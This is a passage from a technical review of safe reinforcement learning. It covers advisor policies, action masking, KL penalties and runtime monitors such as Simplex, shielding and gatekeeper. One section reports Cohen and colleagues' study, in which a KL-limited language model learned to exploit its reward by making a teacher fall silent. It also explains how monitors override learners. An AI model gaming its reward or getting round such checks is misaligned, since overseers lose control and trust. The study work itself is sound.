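Plisnier and colleagues consider the zero gradient an advantage because a backup policy can cover large parts of the environment without disturbing learning elsewhere. But the learner gets no training in how to act in the covered states, and updates from other states still change its policy there because the states share weights. It therefore cannot be expected to behave sensibly near the edge of the table after the backup policy is removed.

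### Forbidding some actions and leaving a choice

Hard advice often rules out a few actions and leaves the rest to the learner. Game-playing programs have long used this method, known as invalid action masking. The program replaces the score of each illegal action with a large negative number before the softmax. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved that the resulting update is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In their example, four actions have equal scores and the third is illegal. After the first action earns a reward of 1, the masked update changes the scores in the proportions 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, leaving the illegal action's score unchanged.

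One test of masks used a simple strategy game in which a worker collects resources, on maps of four sizes. On the largest map, a random choice of unit is valid only about 0.3 per cent of the time. The masked learner earned 40 points per episode on that map. Learners without a mask faced at most a points penalty for invalid choices, and they averaged no more than half a point.

The same study qualifies the warning about replaced actions. Huang and Ontañón also trained a learner that drew its actions from the masked policy but computed its updates as if there were no mask. The study used PPO, a robust variant of policy gradient, which should have diverged according to the 2018 footnote. The learner still earned 38.5 points on the largest map, though it needed 49 per cent of the training steps to solve the task, compared with 18 per cent for the correct update. The masks covered illegal moves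 instead of a teacher's orders, which may partly explain why the result differed from the footnote's prediction. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) later found the correct update clearly better in the full game. A mismatched update may still work in a small task, but a builder has no reason to accept it when the correct one is so easy to write.

Huang and Ontañón then removed the masks from trained agents. On the largest map, the score fell from 40 to about 17, and the agent picked an invalid unit about 150 times in an episode of at most 200 steps. These mistakes only waste time in the game, but removing a mask that kept a robot from driving off a table would be dangerous.

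*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) explains that when an agent trains without a mask, updates against an action in states where it is invalid also suppress it in unvisited states where it is valid, because the states share features. In the same way, a robot that learns from penalties not to go forward at the edge may also go forward less often in the middle.

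### When the advice is wrong

A bad advisor can still harm a learner whose updates are mathematically correct. In the earlier two-state example, where the advisor forces a loss, Q-learning assigns moving on a value of 10 and SARSA assigns it −10. The policy-gradient learner gets no gradient from the forced step. But it chose to move on, and the return for that choice includes the 10-point loss, so it learns to stay.

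The agent learns to avoid the place where it gets bad advice, which it can do only because there is another route. It ends up with 1 point, where an unadvised agent would earn 10, so Plisnier and colleagues are too generous in describing this as ignoring bad advice.

They also examined wrong soft advice in a one-state example. The first action earns 1 point and the second earns nothing, but the advisor gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. Methods such as Q-learning and SARSA usually keep exploring at some small rate ε, so their own policy never gives the second action a probability below ε. With ε at 0.001, the mixture picks the second action about 9 per cent of the time, and with ε at 0.01 it does so half the time. SARSA coped with the forced action in the two-state example, but it can't overcome this advice. A policy-gradient learner can, because its own probability for the second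 action can approach zero.

A learner may take a long time to overcome advice against a good action. If it starts out undecided, the mixture lets it try that action on only one visit in a hundred, and the expected update to the action's score is about 25 times smaller than it would be without advice. Plisnier and colleagues suspect that advice is easier for the learner to ignore when it favours one action less sharply. The arithmetic supports them, so a less certain advisor should spread its probabilities more evenly across the actions.

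### What the experiments found

Directed Policy Gradient was first tested in Five Rooms, a simulated grid of 29 by 27 cells. The agent starts in one corner, earns 100 points for reaching the opposite one, and loses 0.1 points with every step. It chooses among five commands, four that lead to doors and one that leads to the goal. A program that knew the best route played the human teacher, and its design was inspired by a small sample of real people giving advice.

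In one comparison, a teacher intervened about 1,000 times over 1,000 episodes, dictating the right command to one learner and deducting 5 points from the other after a wrong command. The dictated commands raised returns early on and kept them higher to the end. The penalties made no measurable difference at first and helped slightly later.

In another comparison, the teacher intervened at every opportunity and stopped after giving one learner 700 pieces of advice and the other 10,000 punishments. The advised learner caught up with the punished one and finished marginally ahead. These totals are not quite comparable, because a piece of advice identifies the right command out of five, while a punishment only rules one out.

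More seriously, the zero gradient means that if the teacher dictated every command until the 700 pieces of advice ran out, the learner would have received no updates from those steps and started its unadvised training with its original weights. Plisnier and colleagues do not discuss this, so the result is weak evidence that 700 pieces of advice can teach a policy. The effect of occasional advice is easier to explain. Each dictated command took the agent closer to the goal, where its own choices, which did produce updates, led to the reward more often.

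The 2019 experiment, with a robot on a table, combined the backup policy with a second piece of hard advice, a rule that turned the robot towards the correct docking angle when it was close to the charger. Elsewhere the advice was all ones, which left the learner's action probabilities unchanged. Plisnier and colleagues compared the Actor-Advisor with a learner that had no advice and with a plain policy-gradient learner whose actions the same two rules overrode. The unadvised learner was slow, and the Actor-Advisor did better than the plain learner with overrides. Because both rules were always active together, the experiment cannot show how much the backup policy contributed alone. It also measured returns but did not count falls.

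In the test with two simulated houses, an agent trained in the first house advised a beginner in the second. The advisor's policy was almost deterministic, so using it directly would have determined almost every move, including moves into walls. Plisnier and colleagues therefore added 1 to each of its probabilities. Of the four possible moves, the advisor's favourite then had a weight of about 2 and the others about 1, so the advice could at most double the odds of one move relative to another. The beginner learned much faster with this advice than an agent without help. The advisor itself had great difficulty adapting when it was moved to the second house and left to retrain.

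An advisor can also be a second learner working on the same task. In the 2019 paper, a Q-learning network, which can reuse old experience, advised a policy-gradient learner, which can't. On the table, the pair initially learned faster than the Q-learner alone. *Transfer Learning Across Simulated Robots With Different Sensors* (2019) applied the method to robots that perceive different things, and notes that a learner with more informative sensors can eventually outperform its advisor.

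In the 2023 study, Plisnier and colleagues moved to a simulated industrial task in which three air compressors had to keep a tank between 3 and 5 bars while using little energy. Controllers from similar installations served as advisors. Several advisors helped more than one did, and advice worked better than loading an old controller. The method picks one advisor at random at each step. This is reasonable for sharing experience but would undermine a safeguard, because if only one of three advisors forbids an action, its veto applies a third of the time. Multiplying all three policies would preserve every veto.

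All these tasks were simulated, most were very small, and no human gave advice while a learner was training. The results support the method as a way to speed up learning, but provide little evidence about safety on a real machine.

### Handing over whole steps

An older method chooses between two policies at each step instead of mixing their action probabilities. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Fernández and Veloso, 2006) has the learner follow a past policy with probability ψ and its own policy otherwise. In the paper's experiments, ψ started each episode at 1 and shrank by 5 per cent at each step, falling below a half after 14 steps and below a tenth after 45. The past policy therefore led the agent to promising states early in the episode, and the learner's own policy then took over. The method requires an off-policy learner such as Q-learning.

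Fernández and Veloso tested this method on a simulated office floor with a different goal for each task. A past policy whose goal was in the same room as the new one raised the average gain (the discounted reward per episode) above 0.15 within 100 episodes. Without a past policy, a purely greedy learner's gain rose slowly to almost 0.1, and a learner that began by acting randomly and gradually became greedier ended with the highest gain. Past policies for very different goals kept the gain below 0.05, which was worse than having no advisor. An extended version chose among a library of past policies according to the gain each had produced so far. It soon favoured a useful policy if the library contained one, and otherwise did about as well as a greedy learner with no past policy.

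Plisnier and colleagues see an advantage in the product rule because nobody has to set ψ. But the builder still has to decide how sharp the advice should be, as they did when they added 1 to the old policy's probabilities. For safety, the more important difference is that policy reuse cannot forbid an action unless ψ stays at 1. If the past policy never drives forward, the learner gives driving forward a probability of 0.7 and ψ is 0.5, the robot still drives forward 35 per cent of the time.

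### Charging the learner for departing from a trusted policy

A builder can also put the advisor into the learner's objective, by subtracting a penalty that grows as the two policies diverge. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_A) = Σ_a π(a) log [ π(a) / π_A(a) ].

It is zero when the policies agree, and infinite if the learner ever does something to which the advisor gives no probability at all. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. In a single state, the learner chooses π to maximise

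Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − β KL(π ‖ π_A),

where Q(a) is the value of action a and β is the price of each nat. Setting the derivative for each action to zero, with the probabilities fixed to add up to 1, gives log π(a) = log π_A(a) + Q(a)/β + a constant. Hence

π(a) ∝ π_A(a) exp(Q(a)/β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same form for language models. It is the product rule again, with exp(Q/β) in the place of the learner's probabilities. (Over many steps, Q also has to include the penalties still to come.)

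A learner under the product rule can cancel soft advice and settle on the policy with the highest reward, but a KL penalty continues to apply whenever the learner departs from the advisor's policy, so the advisor still shapes the final policy.

A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. Suppose the advisor gives an unwanted action a probability of 0.001, and the reward makes this action worth 10β more than any other. Its weight is 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22, against 0.999 for all the other actions together. The learner therefore takes the unwanted action about 96 per cent of the time, which adds about 9.6β in value and incurs a penalty of about 6.4β. Doubling β would reduce the action's share to about 13 per cent, but it would also weaken the effect of every useful reward. As with the product rule, the action is ruled out only if the advisor gives it a probability of zero.

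### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

An advisor may give a probability of 0.001 to something that the people it imitates would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024; peer-reviewed version by Cohen and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern, mainly about language models. Developers first train such a model to predict human text, then improve it by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that keeps it near the predictive model. The developers trust the humans, but the penalty measures the model's distance from an imitation of them.

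A small KL divergence from an imitator does not guarantee a small KL divergence from the operator it imitates. For example, an operator may never drive at the edge of the table, while the imitator gives this a probability of 0.001 because it has seen too little data to exclude it. The imitator is still very close to the operator by the standard that imitation learning uses. A learner that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the operator, because it sometimes does what the operator never does.

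In an unfamiliar situation, the argument continues, a careful imitator has to give some probability to many actions that the humans would not take, and a reward-seeking learner can increase the probability of whichever one earns the most reward. Policies that nearly maximise reward also tend to have short descriptions ("do whatever makes this number largest"), and an imitator that prefers simple explanations is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour.

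Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator called Solomonoff induction. It considers every computable way of predicting what comes next and gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its program's length in bits. Suppose an event E happens for the first time. For any target value v below the best achievable one, as the imitator's own model of the world predicts it, there is then a policy that exceeds v and whose KL divergence from the imitator stays below a limit proportional to

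d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ).

K is the length of the shortest program that computes the expression in brackets, U is the reward being maximised, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The limit covers all the remaining steps together, however many there are, and it doesn't depend on how safe the human demonstrators were.

The proof pairs every program in the imitator's collection with a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and pursues the reward afterwards. If the twin is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Because their predictions match until E happens, no amount of training before then reduces the twin's weight relative to the original's. When E happens, a learner can switch to the twin's behaviour with a one-time penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, and no further penalty.

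More training data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new one takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this program grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so the experiment tested for the same pattern in a real model, Mixtral, which was close to the state of the art at the time. The learner played a teacher in a written conversation, and the untrained model played the student. The reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored by another model. The learner had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

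With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. Each empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, and the teacher's silence allowed many such replies. The teacher used most of its budget at the beginning to establish the silence. After that, the base model also predicted silence, so each further step used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher established the silence only some of the time. Another language model, asked to compare transcripts, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 89 per cent of cases and to the 10-nat teacher in 85 per cent.

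A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would stay silent when a student says "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the learner stayed within its budget relative to the base model but moved further than that from the humans the model imitates. They also found that longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of silences, and they advise developers to limit the total divergence instead of the average per word.

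The experiment supports only part of the argument. Silence was simple, but not because it maximised the reward, so the experiment did not test the link between high reward and short descriptions. The harm was limited to a teacher being rude. The reward was deliberately easy to exploit, because the experiment was designed to test whether a KL limit would make up for a flawed reward.

Using another measure of distance would not solve the problem. Total variation does worse than KL divergence. It roughly measures how much probability has moved from some actions to others. Under a limit on total variation, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the trusted policy is perfect. A limit of 5 per cent would let the learner put 5 per cent probability on an action that the advisor forbids, whereas any finite limit on KL divergence would rule this out because the divergence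 would be infinite.

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator. Suppose three models of the operator remain plausible, and they give forward, left and right the probabilities (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0, 0.7, 0.3). An ordinary imitator that weights them equally gives forward a probability of 0.17. A pessimistic imitator takes the lowest probability for each action, which gives 0, 0.5 and 0.2, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the operator does. Any limit on KL divergence from the imitator then also holds for divergence from the operator, and everything the operator would never do is forbidden. The guarantee requires the true model to be in the collection from the start and the threshold for plausibility to be low enough.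 Nobody yet has a practical way to compute such an imitator for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to substitute a handful of trained networks where mistakes could be catastrophic.

### Objections to staying close

In the discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another said that a person might gladly reward an AI for curing malaria even if its steps towards the cure were unlike anything that person would have done. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this. They claim to offer a route to decent performance without catastrophe, and accept that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could hold back a system more capable than people. This limitation matters less for the advisors discussed here, because a backup policy is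 supposed to restrict the learner only where there is danger.

A commenter in the same discussion compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. They suggested applying the penalty to summaries of the text as well as to single words, so that a conversation would have to look normal as a whole. The suggestion is untested, and the commenter was unsure whether odd conversations would have improbable summaries.

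A separate forum question, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, asks whether closeness to a base model explains why language models seldom pursue their goals in bizarre ways. One reply suggests that the KL penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model can still exploit its reward after several well-written paragraphs. This is one person's intuition, but it fits the silent teacher, which incurred almost all of the penalty for its change of plan in the first few exchanges.

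## Deciding when the advisor takes control

The product rule and the KL penalty let an advisor influence every step. A backup policy usually does nothing until the learner is about to make a mistake that the backup could not correct, and the monitor has to detect that moment. The backup cannot prevent the harm if the monitor hands over too late, and the learner may never finish its task if the monitor hands over too early. Monitors decide by predicting where the system will go next, so their reliability is limited by the accuracy of their model of the system.

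### Simplex: two controllers and a switch

The Simplex architecture, popularized by Sha, pairs an unverified controller, here the learner, with a backup policy that engineers have verified in advance. They must also verify the monitor, called the decision module.

In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) have the backup take over if the learner's action would move the system, within one time step, to a state from which the backup might not recover. They list three ways to apply this rule. If the system is predictable, the monitor can simulate the action for one step. If the system is uncertain, the monitor can compute every state that might follow and check them all. Alternatively, the monitor can shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the system can move in one step, and override the learner whenever the current state lies outside the smaller set.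 This third method takes the least computation but also overrides harmless actions, because it ignores the learner's proposed action.

The monitor has to look a step ahead because the machine keeps moving between checks. The car in the earlier example needs 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. Suppose the monitor checks it every half second and the learner proposes to accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared. At 4.5 metres from the wall the car can still stop, but half a second later it would be 3.4 metres away, travelling at 2.25 metres per second, and would need 5.06 metres to stop. It covers 1.06 metres in that half second, so the backup must take over at about 6.1 metres from the wall. If the learner instead proposes to brake at 4.5 metres, a monitor that simulates the action can leave the learner in control.

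### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the backup stays in control after a switch until someone re-enables the main controller by hand. If the main controller were a learner early in training, this rule would leave it idle after its first mistake.

But a monitor that returns control as soon as it can may have to take it back almost immediately. Suppose the car is 6 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second. Accelerating for half a second would leave 4.94 metres, less than the 5.06 it would then need to stop, so the backup brakes. At the next check, the car is 5.06 metres from the wall and has slowed to 1.75 metres per second. Accelerating for half a second now would bring it back to 2 metres per second with 4.13 metres left, just over the 4 it would need, so the monitor lets the learner accelerate. Half a second later the backup has to brake again, and the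 car stops about 12 centimetres from the wall. The car is safe throughout, but switching between braking and accelerating makes the ride uncomfortable.

Rapidly switching between two controllers can make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a dwell time, a minimum period for which the backup keeps control. The delivery robot in the study has to stay within a metre of its path on a pavement two metres wide. The learner regains control only when the dwell time has passed and its next action would keep the robot in the region where the backup is known to work.

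The Neural Simplex Architecture has two rules for returning control to the learner. Under one, the monitor simulates the learner in control for a fixed number of steps and returns control only if none of them would trigger an override. Under the other, it waits until the system is far from any state that would trigger an override.

Phan and colleagues used the second rule for a simulated rover among obstacles. The rover's top speed is 0.8 metres per second and it can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs at most 0.2 metres to stop. The designers added 0.2 metres of clearance and a centimetre for the gaps between sensors, so at top speed the backup takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres. The learner regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the farthest the rover can travel in five steps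 of 0.1 seconds, so the backup cannot take over again for at least four steps.

Any rule for returning control to the learner must never do so when the learner's first action would trigger an override. Beyond that, the choice of rule affects performance but not safety. The monitor overrode the rover's learner in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs, and in those runs the backup drove for an average of about 156 steps, or 16 seconds. The architecture also retrains the learner while the backup drives, to make the learner less likely to repeat the mistake.

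In a second case study, an artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes, the learner sets the dose of insulin. The device cannot remove insulin from the body, so the backup can only switch off the pump. The monitor simulates the patient's blood glucose with the pump off and overrides any dose after which glucose could still fall below 4 millimoles per litre. It uses the first hand-back rule. The check protects only against low glucose. The controller is also supposed to keep glucose below 11 millimoles per litre, and glucose will rise above that if the pump stays off for long enough, so an assessor would have to ask for a separate safeguard against high glucose.

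### Checking each plan instead of verifying the backup

Simplex requires a backup controller that is proved safe, but for many machines nobody knows how to prove this. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) removes the need for the proof by having the monitor check every fallback plan while the system is running.

At each step the learner proposes a command. The backup policy then generates a plan that begins with this command and ends with one the machine can repeat forever, such as staying parked. If the monitor predicts that this plan will keep the system safe indefinitely, it stores the plan in place of the previous one. If not, or if the check takes too long, it discards the new plan and keeps the old one. The machine then carries out the next command of the stored plan, so it follows the learner's command only if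 the plan beginning with that command passed the check.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the learner and the backup do, provided that it starts with a safe plan in memory and the monitor accepts only plans that are permanently safe. After the system carries out the first command of such a plan, the rest of the plan is still safe from the new state, and only another safe plan can replace it.

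A monitor that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem. A second theorem therefore states that the learner keeps full control when each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real components will fall short of these conditions, so the learner will lose control more often than necessary.

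In the first case study, simulated robots started on a circle of radius 10 units and had to swap sides while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Both the main controller and the backup chose commands by solving optimisation problems, and the experimenters made them unreliable by stopping the calculations early. With seven robots, the backup's plan at step 11 would have made two robots' paths cross. The monitor rejected it and used the plan from the previous step, which steered the robots apart. With twelve robots, the monitor fell back on a stored plan ten times. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

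The monitor's test of permanent safety can approve unsafe plans, however. It checks that the robots keep their distance until the plan ends, and that their straight courses from then on do not cross. But parallel courses half a unit apart never cross, and a fast robot that starts ten units behind a slow one on such courses will pass it well inside the 1.7-unit limit. Comparing the predicted distances directly would fix this. Proving the monitor's test correct is more important in this architecture because the backup no longer needs a proof.

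In the second study, F-16s in a detailed flight simulation started at evenly spaced points on a circle and flew towards its centre. The main controller simply flew each aircraft to the opposite side. The backup used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks give turning advice for a pair of aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues adapted them to larger groups, where there was little reason to trust them.

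When the networks controlled three aircraft without a monitor, two passed 175 feet apart, well under the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. A monitor that enforced 1,500 feet kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but overcautious, keeping the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The monitored aircraft passed at 1,600 feet and strayed less from their courses. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision. The monitored aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart and, without being programmed to, flew in a pattern similar to a roundabout.

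The monitor in these flights predicted the future with the same equations that the simulator used, so its forecasts were more accurate than they would be for a real aircraft. Computing time may also be a problem. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. A single processor simulating all fifteen would cover only about 7 seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, far less than the nearly two minutes it takes to cross the circle. The system would stay safe by following its stored plans, but the main controller would seldom be in control unless several processors shared the work.

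### Model predictive shielding

Where a backup policy already exists as a program, the monitor can run that program in simulation and does not need to store plans. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proposed this for learners trained in a simulator and then put to work on a real robot. At every step the monitor does the following:

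1. It takes the action the learner proposes and simulates it for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated system reaches the terminal region without first leaving the safe set, the state is recoverable, and the robot carries out the learner's action.
4. If the simulated system leaves the safe set, or has not reached the terminal region after N steps, the robot carries out the backup's action instead.

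For the car, these steps reproduce the 6.1-metre rule, but a computer can also follow them when nobody can write down a formula for the stopping distance.

By the theorem, a robot under this monitor never leaves the safe set, provided that it starts in the terminal region, the monitor knows exactly how it moves, and its motion is deterministic. The proof shows by induction that a robot in a recoverable state is still in one after the next step.

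If the monitor lets the learner act, the next state is recoverable because it has just passed the test. If the monitor overrides the learner, the backup acts from the current state, which is recoverable by assumption, so the backup's path from there stays safe and ends in the terminal region. The next state lies on this path, and the rest of the path leads safely to the terminal region, so the next state is also recoverable. (If the robot is already in the terminal region, the backup keeps it there.) Since the first state is recoverable, all later states are too, and the robot stays safe because every recoverable state is safe.

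The proof doesn't depend on how the learner chooses its actions, so it holds even if the learner is badly trained or its policy changes from step to step. The monitor may also stop a slow calculation and override the learner, because overriding is always safe from a recoverable state.

The monitor tests one state at a time, which is much easier than calculating the whole recoverable set in advance. The standard tool for that calculation typically cannot handle more than four state variables (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021, *Backup Control Barrier Functions*), and each of the F-16s above has sixteen.

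Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to travel to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of upright. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learner kept the pole up without help. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe, while the shielded version stayed safe throughout. A third version, whose backup could hold the pole upright but could not bring a moving cart to that position, was also safe. It hardly moved, though, because the learner could never leave the small region where the pole was already balanced.

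Even here the theorem does not strictly apply, because Bastani calculated the terminal region from an approximation of the cart's equations. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) also states that safety is in general impossible to guarantee when random disturbances affect the motion. A builder with no model to simulate needs another kind of rule. The SAILR method, for example, overrides the agent's action when it looks sufficiently worse than the backup's.

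### When a later retreat is better

Suppose the car is travelling at a steady 2 metres per second towards a level crossing five metres wide, where a rule forbids it to stop on the tracks. The crossing begins 4.5 metres ahead, and no train is coming. If the car drives on for half a second and then brakes, it will stop half a metre onto the crossing, so the shield brakes now and the car stops in front of the tracks. If the car instead drove on for three seconds before braking, it would stop half a metre beyond the far side. But the shield only checks whether the car could brake safely half a second from now, so at such low speeds the car can never cross.

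Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup". The learner planned to drive across, which was safe, but the monitor rejected the plan because a different manoeuvre, an early retreat, would have been unsafe. The more awkward the backup's manoeuvre is at a given place, the more often the monitor will interrupt a learner that was never going to need that manoeuvre.

*gatekeeper*, which Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022) introduced for machines in unfamiliar and changing surroundings, deals with this by searching for a suitable time to switch to the backup. The monitor takes the learner's plan for the next several seconds and, for different switching times, predicts the path that follows the plan until the switch and the backup afterwards. A path is valid if it stays in the safe set and ends in the terminal region. In the original version, the monitor commits the machine to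 the valid path with the latest switch. It searches again as new plans arrive, and if it finds no valid path, the machine continues along the one it committed to earlier. The car at the crossing would commit to driving for at least three seconds, and by then a new search would probably have moved the switch to a later time.

Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, prove that a committed path is safe forever, although the monitor checks only a finite stretch of it, because the backup keeps the system in the terminal region once the path reaches it. They also let the monitor choose the switch that departs least from the learner's plan, by any measure the builder prefers, and they limit how much worse the result can be than the best safe path. The path matches the plan until the switch, so if the builder counts each second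 off the plan as one point, a ten-second plan with a switch after seven seconds can be at most three points worse than the best safe path.

A test of gatekeeper simulated three aircraft flying in formation past 24 zones that weapons could reach. The leader's path was known to be safe, so the backup for the others was to join it. gatekeeper kept all three aircraft out of the zones and needed 3.61 seconds of computing for the whole flight. A general-purpose optimiser took 302.65 seconds and let aircraft enter the zones. A filter with no backup policy also let aircraft enter them. The test ignored collisions between the aircraft, which is a serious omission because the backup sends them all to the same path.

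The longer search also requires more of the learner. A shield needs only the learner's next action, but gatekeeper relies on everything the learner will do before the switch. A second into its crossing, the car can no longer brake safely, and if the learner then abandoned its plan, the car would be left on the tracks. Agrawal and Panagou avoid this because the machine follows the committed path and not the learner's latest choice. In the version that Kim and colleagues describe, the learner's policy chooses afresh at each step, and the guarantee holds only if that policy is fixed and always gives the same action in the same state. A learner that explores at random or updates its weights along the way breaks this condition, so the builder has to record the learner's plan and make the machine follow it.

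### Adjusting the action instead of replacing it

All these monitors either accept the learner's action or throw it away. A backup control barrier function changes the action by the smallest amount that will keep the system recoverable. Chen and colleagues explain the method with a braking example much like the car. Let D be the distance to the wall and

h = D − v²/2b,

which is the road that would be left over if the car braked fully now. As long as h is not negative, the car can stop in time. The filter limits how fast h may shrink:

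dh/dt ≥ −kh,

where k is a positive number that the builder chooses. (The method allows other functions of h on the right-hand side.) The car may use up its spare road quickly when it has plenty and must slow down as it runs out. If u is the car's acceleration, dh/dt equals −v(1 + u/b), so the limit becomes

u ≤ b(kh/v − 1).

Suppose the speed is 2 metres per second, b is 0.5 and k is 1 per second. At 8 metres from the wall, h is 4 and the car may accelerate at 0.5, so the filter changes nothing if the learner chooses exactly that acceleration. At 6 metres and the same speed, the car may hold its speed but not increase it. At 5 metres it has to brake gently, at 0.25, and at 4 metres it has to brake as hard as it can. The filter intervenes earlier than the shield but much more smoothly. Doubling k would let the learner accelerate freely until the car is 6 metres from the wall, but the car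 would then have to slow more abruptly. These figures assume that the filter corrects the action continuously. If it checked only every half second, the builder would have to add a margin.

Most machines have no such formula, so a computer predicts the backup's path from the current state. It measures the safety margin at selected moments along the path and at its end, and limits how fast each margin may shrink. It then looks for the permitted action closest to the learner's. Chen and colleagues prove that such an action always exists if the current state is recoverable, because the backup's action qualifies. While the system follows the backup, the predicted path stays the same, so the margins along it cannot shrink; in the car, for example, full braking makes dh/dt exactly zero.

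The method works only if the filter can adjust actions by degrees. The filter can reduce an acceleration from 0.5 to 0.2, but the robot on the table had only three moves, with no intermediate action between turning left and going forward. The filter would also stop the car at the level crossing, because it measures its margins along a retreat that begins immediately.

### Three monitors on the same tasks

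In April 2026, Kim and colleagues published simulations comparing barrier functions, shielding and gatekeeper, all using the same backup policies. One task was the corridor described earlier, where a robot on its way to a goal can escape a moving obstacle only by sheltering in a pocket in the wall. In the other, a car drives along a clear motorway lane. Its backup policy is to move to an empty lane, which means crossing a lane where another vehicle is moving. Both tasks used hand-written controllers instead of a learner.

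| | Barrier function | Shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: steps left to the main controller | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Corridor: reached the goal | No | No | Yes |
| Corridor: average computing time | 10.33 ms | 1.31 ms | 10.86 ms |
| Motorway: steps left to the main controller | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Motorway: reached the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Motorway: average computing time | 27.90 ms | 2.64 ms | 3.63 ms |

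In the corridor, the barrier function and the shield sent the robot back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket while the obstacle passed once and then set off for the goal, because the monitor could determine that a later switch would still work. On average, gatekeeper approved the main controller for 6 seconds ahead, while the shield approved it for 0.06 seconds.

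The motorway car had no reason to leave its lane, but the barrier function and the shield started the lane change because their test of safety was whether the car could still make it. All three reached the goal, so the lower percentages did not mean failure here, but on a real road an unnecessary lane change adds risk.

gatekeeper's longer search took about eight times as much computing as shielding in the corridor. Kim and colleagues removed most of this difference by testing the switching times in parallel, which brought the average down to 1.30 milliseconds in the corridor and 2.97 on the motorway.

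Kim and colleagues also prove that shielding is a special case of gatekeeper that tries only one switching time. So in any given state, gatekeeper leaves the main controller alone whenever shielding would, as long as its search includes the shield's switching time. This does not guarantee that gatekeeper intervenes less over a whole journey, because two robots that have made different decisions will soon be in different states.

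The percentages deserve less confidence, because each is an average over five trials with different starting conditions and the review doesn't report how much the trials varied. Both tasks also contain the situation gatekeeper was designed for, in which an early retreat fails and a later one works. The three methods might hardly differ on an open road with good brakes. Dimitra Panagou co-wrote the review and co-invented gatekeeper, so it would be better for an independent group to choose the next set of tasks, though her involvement is no reason to doubt the proof.

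gatekeeper's advantage in the corridor also depended on a long forecast. The monitor considered up to 10 seconds of the main controller's plan followed by 12 seconds of the backup, so it had to know where the obstacle would be for as long as 22 seconds. The shield needed to know for about 12. The simulated obstacle moved at a constant speed, but a pedestrian may turn round at any moment, and a monitor that allowed for every turn would find far fewer late switches that were sure to work. If the builder shortens the search to match what the forecast can support, gatekeeper behaves more and more like the shield.

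A builder with a learning agent might therefore begin with shielding, which takes little computation and works with a learner whose policy keeps changing. If the learner keeps getting stuck where a later retreat would be safe, and the environment is predictable enough, the longer search is worth the extra computation. The builder might also try to improve the backup policy, because one that can retreat safely from more places will reduce overrides under any of these monitors.

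## Training a learner that is sometimes overridden

The guarantees of a shield or a Simplex monitor hold however the learner trains, but the monitor strongly affects how well that training works. After an override, the learner receives a reward and a next state that its own action did not cause, and it can easily learn the wrong lesson from them.

### What overrides do to the learner's data

Learners that control a continuous quantity, such as acceleration, often use an actor-critic method, which has two neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return from each action, like the Q-values described earlier. The critic learns from recorded steps, and the actor then shifts its actions in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

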